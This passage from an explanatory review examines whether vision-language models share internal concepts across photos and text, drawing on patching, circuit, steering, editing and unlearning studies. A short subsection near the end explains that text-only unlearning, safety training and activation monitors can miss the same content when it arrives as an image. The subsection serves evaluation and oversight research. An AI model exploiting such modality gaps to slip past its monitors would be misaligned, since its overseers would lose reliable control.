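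Cornet and colleagues also looked for features of CLIP's image encoder that matched features of text networks better than they matched features of networks trained only on images. The top 1% included features for pets doing something unusual, such as wearing a tie or sitting on a laptop, as well as features for rooms of a house and very different kinds of train. When the researchers compared CLIP with other models trained on both images and text, they again found features for pets doing unusual things, but these did not respond to ordinary pictures of pets.

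One possible reason is that ordinary cats look fairly alike, so a network can learn to group them without captions. A cat in a hat and a dog on a laptop look quite different, and are alike mostly in what people would say about them. If so, captions may have mattered less for CLIP's basic cat feature than for its more unusual categories.

### Mars in a photo and in a word

Evidence from inside a single chatbot comes from Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They studied Gemma 3 4B with transcoders, which have the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder but a different aim. An autoencoder copies the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder takes the input to one of the network's processing steps and learns to produce that step's output, using only a few active features. Researchers can then estimate how much one feature contributes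 to a later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one.

This produces a map of how features lead to the output. People then simplify the map by hand, grouping features that seem to do the same thing.

The supplement to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* describes a case in which the model received a photo of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Early visual features, such as one for planets in general, led to more specific ones and finally to a single joint feature. That feature combined the planet's appearance with the meaning of the word "Mars", and it contributed more than any other to the model's answer. When the researchers replaced the features for the appearance of Mars with those for Earth, the answer changed accordingly, so the visual features helped determine the answer.

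These joint features appeared only from around layer 20 of 34. Before that, visual and verbal features were mostly separate. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* found similarities in much earlier layers of a model of the same type, but those can exist without any single feature responding to both photos and words. The transcoders may also have missed joint features in the early layers, where a larger share of their features was never active and the researchers say they lack a good method for extracting simple visual features.

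The Mars feature is the closest these studies come to the cat feature in question, since it belongs to a model that can hold a conversation and it responds to a photo of Mars. But "Mars" was also the next word the model had to write, so the feature might be partly a motor feature, like "say cat". One could test this with sentences about Mars where the next word is something else. Yang and colleagues also studied only one model, and because people put the circuits together by hand, there is no count of how many things have a joint feature.

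A feature can link photos by a word in the animals' names rather than by the kind of animal they show. When the model processed an image of a sea otter, one of the active features covered pictures of animals with "sea" in their names, including sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers. These animals have little in common apart from the word. Similarly, a feature that responded to photos of cats, catfish and caterpillars would connect images with language, but it wouldn't be a concept of cat.

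## Does changing the representation in one task change the other?

A feature can respond to both cat photos and the word "cat" without affecting the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether the output changes. Patching does this precisely by replacing an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, while keeping the input and weights the same. Any change in the output must then come from the replacement.

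### Putting a cat into a photo of a dog

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vision-language model can use its state for the typed word "cat" when it deals with photos. The procedure would be:

1. Give the model the sentence "My neighbour has a cat" and record its activations at layer 15, at the position of the word "cat".
2. Give it a photo of a dog, ask "What animal is this?", and record its scores for "dog" and "cat".
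3. Run the same photo and question again. At layer 15, overwrite the activations at the image positions that show the dog with the ones from the sentence, and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the new scores with the old ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a request for a caption, and again with the question "What is this animal's baby called?"

If D stands for the score of "cat" minus the score of "dog", the size of the effect on the label is

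effect = (D after patching − D for the dog photo) / (D for a real cat photo − D for the dog photo).

With D at −4 for the dog photo, 4 for a cat photo and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 75%.

If the model now labels the photo "cat", captions it as a cat and calls the baby a kitten, all three outputs can use a state that came from text. The question about the baby is the most informative, because a state that merely made the model more likely to write "cat" would change the label and the caption but wouldn't produce "kitten". The researcher should also patch in the state for an unrelated word, such as "spoon", since the model might stop answering "dog" just because the patch has damaged its representation of the photo. The patch can also go the other way, from a cat photo to the word "dog" in the typed question "What is a baby dog called?", to test text-only dialogue.

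If patching changes nothing, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or one where the model has already passed the information on to other positions. A positive result can also mislead. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and a cat photo produces (2, 0), a dog photo (0, 0) and the word "cat" (0, 2). The next layer adds the two numbers to get its score for "cat". Patching the word's state into the dog photo then gives the same score as the cat photo, an effect of 100%, even though the model never uses the second number for photos. Toy network B would also pass this test, despite having separate units for the photo and the word.

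So patching a word's state into a photo shows that later layers can use that state, but not that photos produce it. To check whether they do, the researcher can set the second number to 0 while the model processes an ordinary cat photo. In this example nothing would change, which would show that the photo and the word have separate states. None of the studies below includes this whole test on cats, but together they cover most of its parts.

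### One task, two circuits

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used patching to find the circuit for a task, the small set of components that is enough to do it. They gave three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks, each in a text version and a matching image version.

| Task | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
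| Counting | A list of objects | A picture of the objects |
| Arithmetic | A typed sum | A picture of the sum |
| Ordering | A description of four coloured objects in a row | A picture of the objects |
| Facts | The name of a person or landmark | A photo of the person or landmark |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A picture of the scene |

A component was either a single neuron or an attention head (a part that moves information between positions), at one position in the input. For each prompt, the researchers chose another prompt for the same task with a different answer. Ideally, they would have patched each component in turn with its activation from the other prompt and measured how far the model shifted towards the other answer. With so many components this would take too long, so they estimated the effect:

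effect ≈ | (a′ − a) × slope |

where a and a′ are the component's activations for the two prompts, and the slope is how steeply the difference between the two answers' scores changes with a. They averaged the slope over five steps between the two inputs. This is a straight-line approximation, so it can misjudge components whose effects are far from linear.

They then kept only the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of all the others with those from the other prompt. If D is now the score of the right answer minus the score of the other one, the circuit's faithfulness is

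faithfulness = (D with only the circuit intact − D with nothing intact) / (D for the whole model − D with nothing intact).

The final circuit was the smallest one with a faithfulness above 80%. On average it contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images. The image circuits are larger partly because images take up more positions, and each component counts separately at each position.

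Only 18% of components, on average, were common to the text circuit and the image circuit for the same task. The researchers also divided each circuit into the parts that read the data (the image or its text equivalent), process the question and produce the answer. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, and corrected it for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − overlap of random circuits) / (1 − overlap of random circuits).

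For example, if two circuits overlap by 20% and random circuits of the same sizes overlap by 10%, the corrected overlap is (0.20 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 11%.

The researchers also tested whether parts of the text and image circuits were interchangeable. For a text prompt, they kept the text circuit's components for reading the data and producing the answer, but the image circuit's components for the question. They repeated this with the other parts, and with images and text reversed.

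| Part of the circuit | Corrected overlap | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image or text | Close to 0 | No better than random components |
| Processing the question | 12% | Little loss |
| Producing the answer | 38% | Little loss |

Unsurprisingly, different components read images and text. The models also relied mostly on different components to process the question, even though its wording was identical in both versions. The components they relied on for images still worked well for text, and vice versa.

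### Different parts, same function

The low overlap doesn't show that the model has separate concepts. Imagine two units that both respond to cats. A cat photo activates them at 3 and 2, and the word "cat" at 2 and 3. The model adds the two activations to get its score for "cat" and caps the score at 1, so either unit would be enough. A search for the smallest circuit could keep only the first unit for the photo and only the second for the word. The overlap would then be zero, even though both units respond to both inputs and swapping them wouldn't change the score.

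Nikankin and colleagues take their results as a sign of this kind of redundancy. If the image circuit's components for the question had been idle when the model read text, keeping them intact in place of the usual ones wouldn't have worked.

"Shared" can therefore refer to the components, to what they do, or to the state they produce. Two attention heads can add the same information to a layer's activations, and a later layer can use it regardless of which head added it. A shared concept, as defined at the start, requires a common state but not common components, so a 12% overlap in components doesn't rule one out.

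Adjusting the components that look up facts for the word "cat" may not change the model's answers about cat photos if the model uses other components to look up the same facts for photos. This is possible even if both sets of components normally produce the same state.

None of the five tasks required the model to tell one animal from another, and all the answers were single words. We can therefore infer a similar pattern for cats only by analogy, and the study provides little evidence about full captions.

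### Giving images more time

Only the part that reads the data couldn't be swapped. To see why, Nikankin and colleagues compared the activations at each image position with those for the matching text at the same layer. The similarity rose through the network, but became high only after the model had moved most of the information to the question's positions. This resembles the explanation that the models recognise things in photos too late to look up facts about them.

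They tried to correct this with back-patching, which copies the activations at the image positions from a late layer into an earlier one. For example, suppose the activations for part of a photo resemble those for the word "cat" only from layer 20, but the model draws on them at layer 15 to process the question. Copying the layer 20 activations into layer 10 would make the information about the cat available in time.

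Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. It also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on a standard set of questions about photos. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each task and reported the best, so the reported gains are somewhat larger than a pair chosen in advance would give.

Back-patching also gives the model more computation, which might help by itself. As a control, the researchers also back-patched text, which is already text-like. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. Repeating the back-patching reduced accuracy almost every time, probably because the activations became increasingly unlike those the layers had processed in training.

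Back-patching raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.4 points on questions about facts, the task closest to asking about a cat in a photo. Pixtral answered 83.4% of these questions correctly from names and 45.0% from photos, and back-patching recovered 2.4 points of that gap. In two of the three models, it usually helped text more than photos on this task. The study didn't limit the questions to people and landmarks that the model could identify, so much of the gap may be due to failed recognition. But the result gives little support to the idea that models miss most of these facts because they recognise the subject too late. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the words of the question may also need more processing to identify what the photo shows, which is similar to what Cohen and colleagues proposed.

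### Why another study finds far more overlap

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, seem to contradict the low overlap. They compared the most active neurons in language models and vision-language models solving multi-step problems. Four of the five pairs of models shared between 68% and 75% of these neurons, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which shared 4,703 out of 6,312 (74.5%). The fifth pair, which they describe as having different underlying language models, shared 48.0%.

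The two studies measure different things:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Text and images in the same model | A text-only model and a vision-language model |
| Problems | Matching versions of each task | Word problems for one model, geometry problems with diagrams for the other |
| What counts | Components that favour the right answer over another | Neurons whose removal changes a layer's output enough, on every problem |
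| Overlap | 18% on average | 48.0–74.5% |

The third row probably explains much of the difference. Removing a neuron that helps the model write grammatical English would change the output on every problem, so Cui and colleagues would count it in both models. Nikankin and colleagues would not, because the neuron would be about equally active whether the right answer was 3 or 5, making a′ − a close to zero. The geometry problems also came with written questions, and both models processed their own written reasoning, so much of the overlap in neurons could come from handling text.

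When Cui and colleagues switched off the common neurons in three vision-language models, the models scored 0 on every benchmark, whereas switching off an equal number of random neurons did much less damage. The common neurons are clearly necessary for multi-step inference, but the result is evidence against the researchers' further conclusion that they are specific to it. One of the benchmarks asks yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a photo, so random answers would be right about half the time. A score of 0 means the models no longer gave usable answers.

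The researchers also copied part of the difference in weights from the text model into these neurons of the vision-language model. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a collection of maths problems with images from 37.5 to 42.1 on one measure. So the vision-language model can use changes that another model learned from text, but better mathematical reasoning doesn't show whether the model has a common internal state for a photo and a word.

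### Instructions that carry from text to photos

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took a state from a run with text and patched it into runs with photos, as in the cat example. But that state represented the task to perform, not what the photo showed.

Luo and colleagues gave a model five written examples, such as "Common Dolphin: calf", without explaining the pattern. Earlier work had found that a language model's activations at the punctuation just before the answer summarise such a pattern. Researchers call these activations a task vector. Luo and colleagues recorded this vector, gave the model a photo of another animal without instructions or examples, and inserted the vector at the corresponding position. If the transfer worked, the model would give the word for that animal's young.

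They tested six tasks with 100 examples each, two of them about animals. These are the results for Idefics2, the best of the three models:

| What the model received with the photo | Latin name | Name of the young | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Written examples in the prompt | 41% | 13% | 18% |
| Examples with photos in the prompt | 43% | 12% | 43% |
| Task vector from written examples | 48% | 62% | 51% |

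To name the young of an animal in a photo, the model needed an instruction, which came from text, and the animal's identity, which came from the photo. It combined them in 62% of cases. The model must therefore have represented the photo in a form it could use with an instruction learned from text. This is some of the best evidence so far for a connection between cat photos and what a model knows about cats from text. However, on the same task, LLaVA-1.5 did no better than repeating the most common answer in the examples, and Mantis-Fuyu did worse.

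Luo and colleagues also took the vector from a different model, the text-only language model on which Idefics2 was built, and average accuracy was 52%. This suggests that the ability came from the language model and survived the training with images.

Idefics2 seems to have had a shared representation of the task while representing images and text separately. In a middle layer, the task vectors clustered by task, whether the examples used photos or words, but the activations for the photos and words clustered by modality. Researchers who looked only at the photo and word activations could have concluded that the model kept everything separate.

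The second and fourth rows of the table also show a limit of patching. When the prompt contained the written examples, the model computed a task vector from them before it reached the photo, but it mostly failed to use the vector and often described the photo instead. It used the vector properly only when the researchers put it in the right place. So a successful patch shows what a model can do with a state, which may be quite different from what it normally does.

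### Steering photos with words

Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them:

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction for the property a researcher wants to strengthen, and α sets how strongly. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took a direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only model Gemma-2-9B. They showed a yellow-orange image to PaliGemma2-10B, a vision-language model built on it, and added the direction at the image positions in layer 20. As they increased α, the most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

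Unlike the test by Wu and colleagues, this one had no second colour as a control. The direction may therefore have made the model see the image as redder, or it may only have made the model more likely to write "red" and, to a lesser extent, similar words such as "orange".

Gan and colleagues also used steering to improve answers. They averaged a language model's activations for words about spatial relations, subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences, and added the result to a vision-language model. Accuracy rose by up to 7.3 percentage points on questions about where things are in a photo, and by up to 3.3 points on counting questions. The scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions of each kind, so these gains would amount to 11 and 5 more correct answers.

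In PaliGemma2-3B, the 7.3-point gain came from steering at the positions of the question's words. Steering at the image positions raised the score by only 2.7 points, and in the larger PaliGemma2-10B it lowered the score by 0.7. Most of the benefit may have come from using a text-derived vector to change how the model processed a written question. This makes the improvement on questions about photos weaker evidence of a connection between images and text than it might seem.

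### Teaching a model that apples are blue

Methods for editing facts change a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits also affect the pictures a model draws, for example whether a model edited to write that apples are blue also draws a blue apple when asked for an apple.

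Edits that change a model's written answers usually don't change its pictures. The researchers made 2,971 edits to properties such as colour and to relations such as a person's occupation. The instructions for the pictures mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one. The most successful edits changed the written answer about 92% of the time, but the best overall score for pictures was 18.5%, for the model BLIP3o-4B. The same edits changed that model's written answers 76.3% of the time.

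Both tasks start from words, so this experiment concerns sharing between the model's written and drawn outputs. The result could mean that the model uses separate knowledge to write about apples and to draw them, or that the edit was shallow. The test of the written answer checked only its first token, so an edit could pass by changing what the model writes after "The colour of an apple is" and almost nothing else about apples. Such an edit wouldn't change the drawings even if the model had a single concept of apple.

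Gao and colleagues propose that the edit changes the signal that guides the drawing, but too weakly to overcome the model's strong tendency to draw a red apple. In support of this, the pictures scored higher when the model first described the relevant fact and then used that description while drawing. Scores rose for every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 points. As with the questions about facts in photos, a model can sometimes make up for a weak internal connection by writing the information down.

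### Forgetting a name but not a face

Unlearning is further training meant to remove something from a model, such as private information. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on facts about 250 people, landmarks, films and other things that the models could identify from both a name and a photo. The training used either text alone or text with photos. The models were then asked about the facts both by name and by photo, using different photos from those in the training.

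These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B with the method that removed the most:

| | Correct when asked by name | Correct when asked with a photo |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| After unlearning from text | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| After unlearning with photos | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Unlearning from text lowered accuracy by 41% of its original value when questions used names, but by only 14% when they used photos. In one example, after unlearning with either of two methods, the model answered that it didn't know where Taylor Swift was born, but still gave the right town when shown her photo. Across all methods, unlearning from text lost an average of 21.2 percentage points of its effect when tested with photos, while unlearning from photos lost 12.2 points when tested with text. A model with 32 billion parameters showed the same asymmetry.

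Unlearning can also weaken when the same question is reworded. After the text-only unlearning in the table, accuracy was 41% below its original value on the original questions and 32% below on reworded ones. Rewording the question thus reduced the effect by about 9 points, while replacing the name with a photo reduced it by about 27. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't fully explain the weaker effect with photos, and the change of modality also matters.

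Even the 14% may overstate how much forgetting carried over from text to photos. Liu and colleagues also asked about related people and things that the model was supposed to remember. With photos, accuracy on those fell from 80.8% to 68.9%, or by 15%, so the text-only training affected the facts it was meant to remove no more than the others. In half of the eight combinations of method and training type, accuracy fell at least as much on the other facts as on the intended ones, and in the rest the difference was at most about 3 percentage points. In contrast, when the model was asked by name, unlearning with photos always lowered accuracy more on the intended facts than on the others, usually by a clear margin.

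Late recognition is one possible explanation. Text-only unlearning could change an early lookup that photos bypass, while unlearning with photos would change later layers that names also pass through. But this doesn't explain why MMKU-Bench found the opposite asymmetry when updating facts. Suppressing an answer may be a different kind of change from learning a new one.

The modality in which the model learned the fact may also matter. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning a fact in the modality where the model had learned it affected both modalities similarly, while unlearning it in the other modality affected them unevenly. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B don't fit that very well, since a model presumably learns most birthplaces from text, and unlearning from text was less effective than unlearning from images.

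Some unlearning methods deliberately target the link from a photo to facts about the person in it. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a method that lowered a measure of leaked information from 50.3 to 7.4 when the model was given the relevant image. The measure fell only from 22.5 to 19.0 with someone else's image, and from 15.5 to 13.2 with a blank image. After the edit, the model leaked more about a person when given someone else's image than when given the relevant one. The edit blocked one way of reaching the information but left most of it in place.

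### Correcting and monitoring a model through text

Someone who corrects a model through text and tests it only through text can easily overestimate the effect. In the Taylor Swift example, the model would have seemed, on a written test, to have lost the fact, although anyone with a photo could still get it. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) also cites several studies in which safety or privacy training in text did not reliably extend to images or sound.

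Testing each fact in several ways would be better. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) proposes three for edited facts: text alone, a photo with a question that doesn't name the subject, and a photo with a question that does. The last is the easiest to pass, because the model can use either the photo or the name. Rewording the question would also help, as would asking for a picture if the model can produce images.

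Testing should begin before the model is changed. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that unlearning scores are hard to interpret if the model never reliably learned the information. If a model couldn't identify the okapi in a photo before unlearning, its failure to answer questions about that photo afterwards isn't evidence that it has forgotten anything. The paper also warns that a model's answers reflect only part of what unlearning changes, and that its activations may change differently.

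A monitor trained only on text to detect a topic in a model's activations has a similar weakness, because the model may represent the topic differently when it appears in a photo. The circuit results suggest that such a monitor would work better at the question and answer positions than at the image positions, since that is where components from one modality could replace those from the other. This is only an inference from which components are interchangeable, so the monitor would still need testing on photos.

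Another option is to have the model name what it sees before it answers, which makes a text-only correction or monitor more likely to work. This helps only if the model names the subject correctly and nobody can get an answer without that step.

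## Does the way a model is built decide the answer?

The models in these studies differ in design, which may explain some of the disagreements between the results. Most follow one of four designs. The table shows how an example of each processes a cat photo.

| Design | Example | What happens to the photo | Where it can first meet the typed word "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two encoders | CLIP | An image encoder turns it into one vector | In the comparison of the final vectors |
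| Encoder, adapter and language model | LLaVA | An encoder turns it into a list of vectors, and an adapter converts them for the language model | In the first layer of the language model |
| One network for mixed tokens | Chameleon | A tokeniser turns it into entries from a fixed list, which one network processes along with text | In the first layer of the network |
| A model that interprets and draws images | BAGEL | One encoder prepares it for answering questions and another for drawing | It varies between models |

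(Chameleon can draw too, so it fits both of the last two rows.)

CLIP's design nearly settles the question. Its image and text encoders stay separate and neither can write text, so training could not give CLIP a single state for recognition, captioning and dialogue. The other three designs allow such a state but don't guarantee it.

### A linear map into a frozen language model

The adapter can be remarkably simple. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that had learned from text alone. They froze both networks and trained only one linear layer between them, using photos with captions. For each vector v from the encoder, the layer computes

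p = Pv

where P is a grid of learned weights and p is the vector that GPT-J receives in place of a word. With CLIP's encoder, each photo became 144 such vectors. The combined system could caption photos and answer questions about them. Training the encoder or the language model as well brought no consistent improvement.

A linear map can rotate, stretch or discard parts of a representation, but it can't carry out the many steps needed to recognise a cat from pixels. The encoder must do most of that work before the map is applied, or GPT-J must finish it afterwards using weights learned from text. In both cases, the caption depends on weights learned before GPT-J received any photo.

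Merullo and colleagues conclude that the two networks organise concepts in a similar way. But a linear map can succeed without that. Suppose an encoder represents a cat, a dog and a car as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that all three are equally far apart. Suppose also that the language model needs (5, 1), (5, 0) and (0, 0), where the cat is much closer to the dog than to the car. The map

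P = [5 5 0; 1 0 0]

A matrix with two rows converts all three things perfectly, although the layouts differ. This only requires the encoder to keep the three things distinct. A harder test would be to train the map without any captions or photos of cats, then show the model a photo of one. If the model still wrote "cat", the map would have had to put cats in the right place based on the positions of other things.

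The choice of encoder made a large difference to how well the language model could name an animal. Merullo and colleagues compared CLIP, which had learned from captions, with an encoder that had learned from category labels and another, BEIT, that had learned from images alone. All three conveyed properties such as an animal's size equally well, but BEIT often failed to convey the exact kind of animal, for example that it was a hippo rather than an elephant. The design was the same in each case, so the difference came from what the encoders had learned.

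Captions can also make the connection look better than it is. Merullo and colleagues point out that a language model that recognises a beach may add a sandcastle to the caption because the two often occur together in text. Likewise, when a model's caption describes a cat on a sofa, the model may have recognised only the cat in the photo.

Other early systems used similar connections. *ClipCap* (2021) used a small transformer as the adapter when the language model was frozen, and the vectors it learned had no readable meaning as text. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) trained one linear layer to map images into a frozen language model's space and another to map text into an image encoder's space.

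*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Schwettmann and colleagues used a linear layer to connect a frozen text-only transformer to an image encoder trained without labels. In the transformer's deeper layers, they found neurons that responded to particular things in images, translated them into matching words and had a causal effect on the captions. The early layers didn't turn the image into words directly.

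Unlike CLIP's multimodal neurons, which only receive pictures, these neurons formed in a network that had only received text. This is good evidence that captioning can reuse parts of a language model that developed for another purpose. But the neurons may help the model write "cat" without representing the animal, like the "say cat" feature described earlier. One could check whether they also respond when the model reads about "the pet that purrs and chases mice". Later studies have traced the match between images and words in more detail, but disagree about which layer it occurs in.

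### One position between the photo and the text

Chameleon uses a single network, not built around an existing language model, that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, whether that is a word or a piece of an image. Its tokeniser first converts each photo into a row of code numbers. Gato, by contrast, was not trained to predict image patches.

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied how information about an image reaches the text that follows it. They compared Chameleon and a similar model, Emu3, with four models built on existing language models, including LLaVA. A special marker separates the image from the text. The researchers prevented the text positions from attending either to the marker or to the image positions, and measured the effect.

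| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Recognition | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captioning | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | Recognition | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Emu3 | Captioning | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA | Recognition | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
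| LLaVA | Captioning | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

(The tasks use different scales, so only scores within a row are comparable.)

In Chameleon, recognition failed almost completely without the marker but got no worse without the image positions. The network had evidently gathered the information for recognition at the marker, which Serra and colleagues call a narrow gate. LLaVA showed the opposite pattern. Emu3 fell in between, but its answers to questions about photos depended more on the image positions than on the marker, so the gate is much clearer in Chameleon.

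The researchers then replaced the marker's activations for a photo of one animal with those for a photo of another. They used ten pairs of animals and the prompt "This animal is a". At the best layers, Chameleon's answer changed to the other animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3's in about 75%. LLaVA's answer didn't change to the other animal.

This is fairly direct evidence about recognition and captioning, since in Chameleon both depend on the activations at one position. The two tasks could still use different parts of those activations, because the replacement experiment tested only the animal's name, not a full caption. The gate isn't evidence about text-only dialogue, because a typed question about cats contains no image and so no marker. The replacement experiment isn't either, because both sets of activations came from photos.

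### Does training on both from the start produce more sharing?

Serra and colleagues found that Chameleon and Emu3, which learned from images and text together, mixed the two less than LLaVA, a language model with an adapter. In Chameleon, the typical cosine similarity between image and text activations stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3 it fell from about 0.2 to 0, while in LLaVA it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. When the researchers grouped nearby activations, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only images or only text.

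As with the modality gap in CLIP, this separation doesn't show that the two models have separate concepts. These averages would not reveal the extra similarity Wu and colleagues found in Chameleon between photos and their own captions.

The training objective may partly explain the separation. In Chameleon, an image position has to predict the next piece of the image and a text position has to predict the next word, so their activations must differ by the last layer. LLaVA predicts only text. But the objective can't be the whole explanation, because two other models in the study, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images and yet mix them with text much as LLaVA does. Both started from existing language models. Serra and colleagues suggest that generating images, training from scratch and using a low-level tokeniser all contribute to the gate. Only Chameleon and Emu3 combine all three, so the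 study can't separate the effects of the three factors.

Overall performance doesn't settle the question either. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared networks that combine images and text in the first layer with networks that first process images in a separate encoder. The error was roughly proportional to C^−0.0492 for the first design and C^−0.0494 for the second, where C is computing power. Ten times the computing power would therefore lower the error by about 11% with either design. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) varied the point in training at which images were added. Adding them early preserved performance on text, while adding them late favoured performance on images, although this advantage shrank in larger models.

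Joint training can help a model for reasons other than shared concepts. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers trained models on text while also teaching them to generate images. Compared with training on text alone, learning to generate plain coloured rectangles lowered perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 0.211, while learning to generate natural photos raised it by 0.075. The rectangles showed nothing that the text described, so the improvement must have had another cause.

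The same paper reports that training on images and text together from early on works better than adding images later. Models that received images late tended to rely on what they had learned from text, which the researchers call "vision laziness". This supports joint training, but it concerns how much a model uses its visual input, not whether it has a shared concept of cat. Nikankin and colleagues found little overlap between the components used for images and text, even in a set of models that included Gemma 3, which was trained on both together.

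### Recognising a cat and drawing one

Models that also draw let researchers test whether two very different outputs, text and images, share a concept. If a model has one concept of cat, the information it uses to answer questions about cats should also be available when it draws one.

*RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 drawing tasks that required knowledge or reasoning. For cats, such a task might be "Draw the pet that purrs and chases mice". The models attempted each task directly, then in two steps, working out the answer in text before drawing it. BAGEL's score rose from 32.7% to 47.7%. All eleven open models improved their average scores, although Janus-Pro gained only 0.2 points. BAGEL gained most on tasks that involved reading computer code, but its score on world-knowledge tasks also rose, from 46% to 74%.

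So BAGEL often had the knowledge but didn't use it when drawing directly. When it writes before drawing, it can work from the written word, as a model can when it names what a photo shows before answering, so the improvement doesn't require a shared internal state. *GIR-Bench* (2025) attributes the problem partly to designs that join a capable language model to a separate image generator through a narrow connection.

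Shi and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, with 400 questions that a helpful drawing should make easier, such as questions about a scrambled photo. All eight models that could do the two-step version did worse on average when they drew first. BAGEL fell from 39.3% to 35.8%. Even a combination of two of the strongest specialised models, one to draw and one to answer, scored only 31.8%. The drawings were probably too inaccurate to help, so these results provide little evidence about shared concepts.

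*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used questions that a model could answer in either text or pictures. For example, a model might have to name a novel's author or draw him. Some of the world-knowledge questions were about animals. The last column below shows how often a model would get both versions right if its success in text and in pictures were unrelated.

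| Model | Right in text | Right in pictures | Right in both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Show-o2 | 86.3% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 48.2% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

If the model had a single store and losses on only one route, the score for both would be about equal to the score for pictures, as in the example of the 100 animals. Most of the results are closer to what we would expect if the successes were unrelated. But the two predictions never differ by more than about eight points, and the automatic judge disagreed with people on 8% of a sample of answers. Random mistakes by the judge would make the successes look less related than they are.

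Wang and colleagues then trained three models to make mistakes, such as treating a microwave oven as a rice cooker, either when naming things or when drawing them. The mistakes barely carried over from one task to the other. The three models had different designs, so the result can't be due to one particular design. However, as with the blue apples, a model could learn a wrong name by changing only the last steps before its answer.

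Invented facts avoid part of this problem, because the model has no old answer to unlearn. In the test from *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* described earlier, three models had to learn 350 invented facts only by drawing, such as the number on a made-up player's shirt. Guessing the answers in text would score 16.0% on average.

| Model | Correct in drawings | Correct in text |
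|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |

The evidence for direct transfer is thin, because only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing on average, mainly on questions about which of two invented countries was larger. It drew the correct shirt number 88% of the time and never gave the correct number in text. (The drawing prompts came from the training data, so it may have memorised some pictures along with their prompts.)

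*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used artificial scenes to test whether learning to draw a concept helps a model recognise it, and vice versa. The researchers removed a concept, such as yellow, from either the drawing data or the captions and questions. Models that learned a colour or shape in one task could not immediately use it in the other. For size, number and spatial relations, learning to recognise a concept helped models draw it, but learning to draw a concept helped them recognise it only for number.

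Yet models that had drawn a colour or shape later learned to recognise it faster than models that had never encountered it. Their accuracy during this extra training averaged 0.13 to 0.27 higher. Drawing had taught them something useful that they couldn't yet use in their answers. GPV-1 may have had the same problem with held-out objects.

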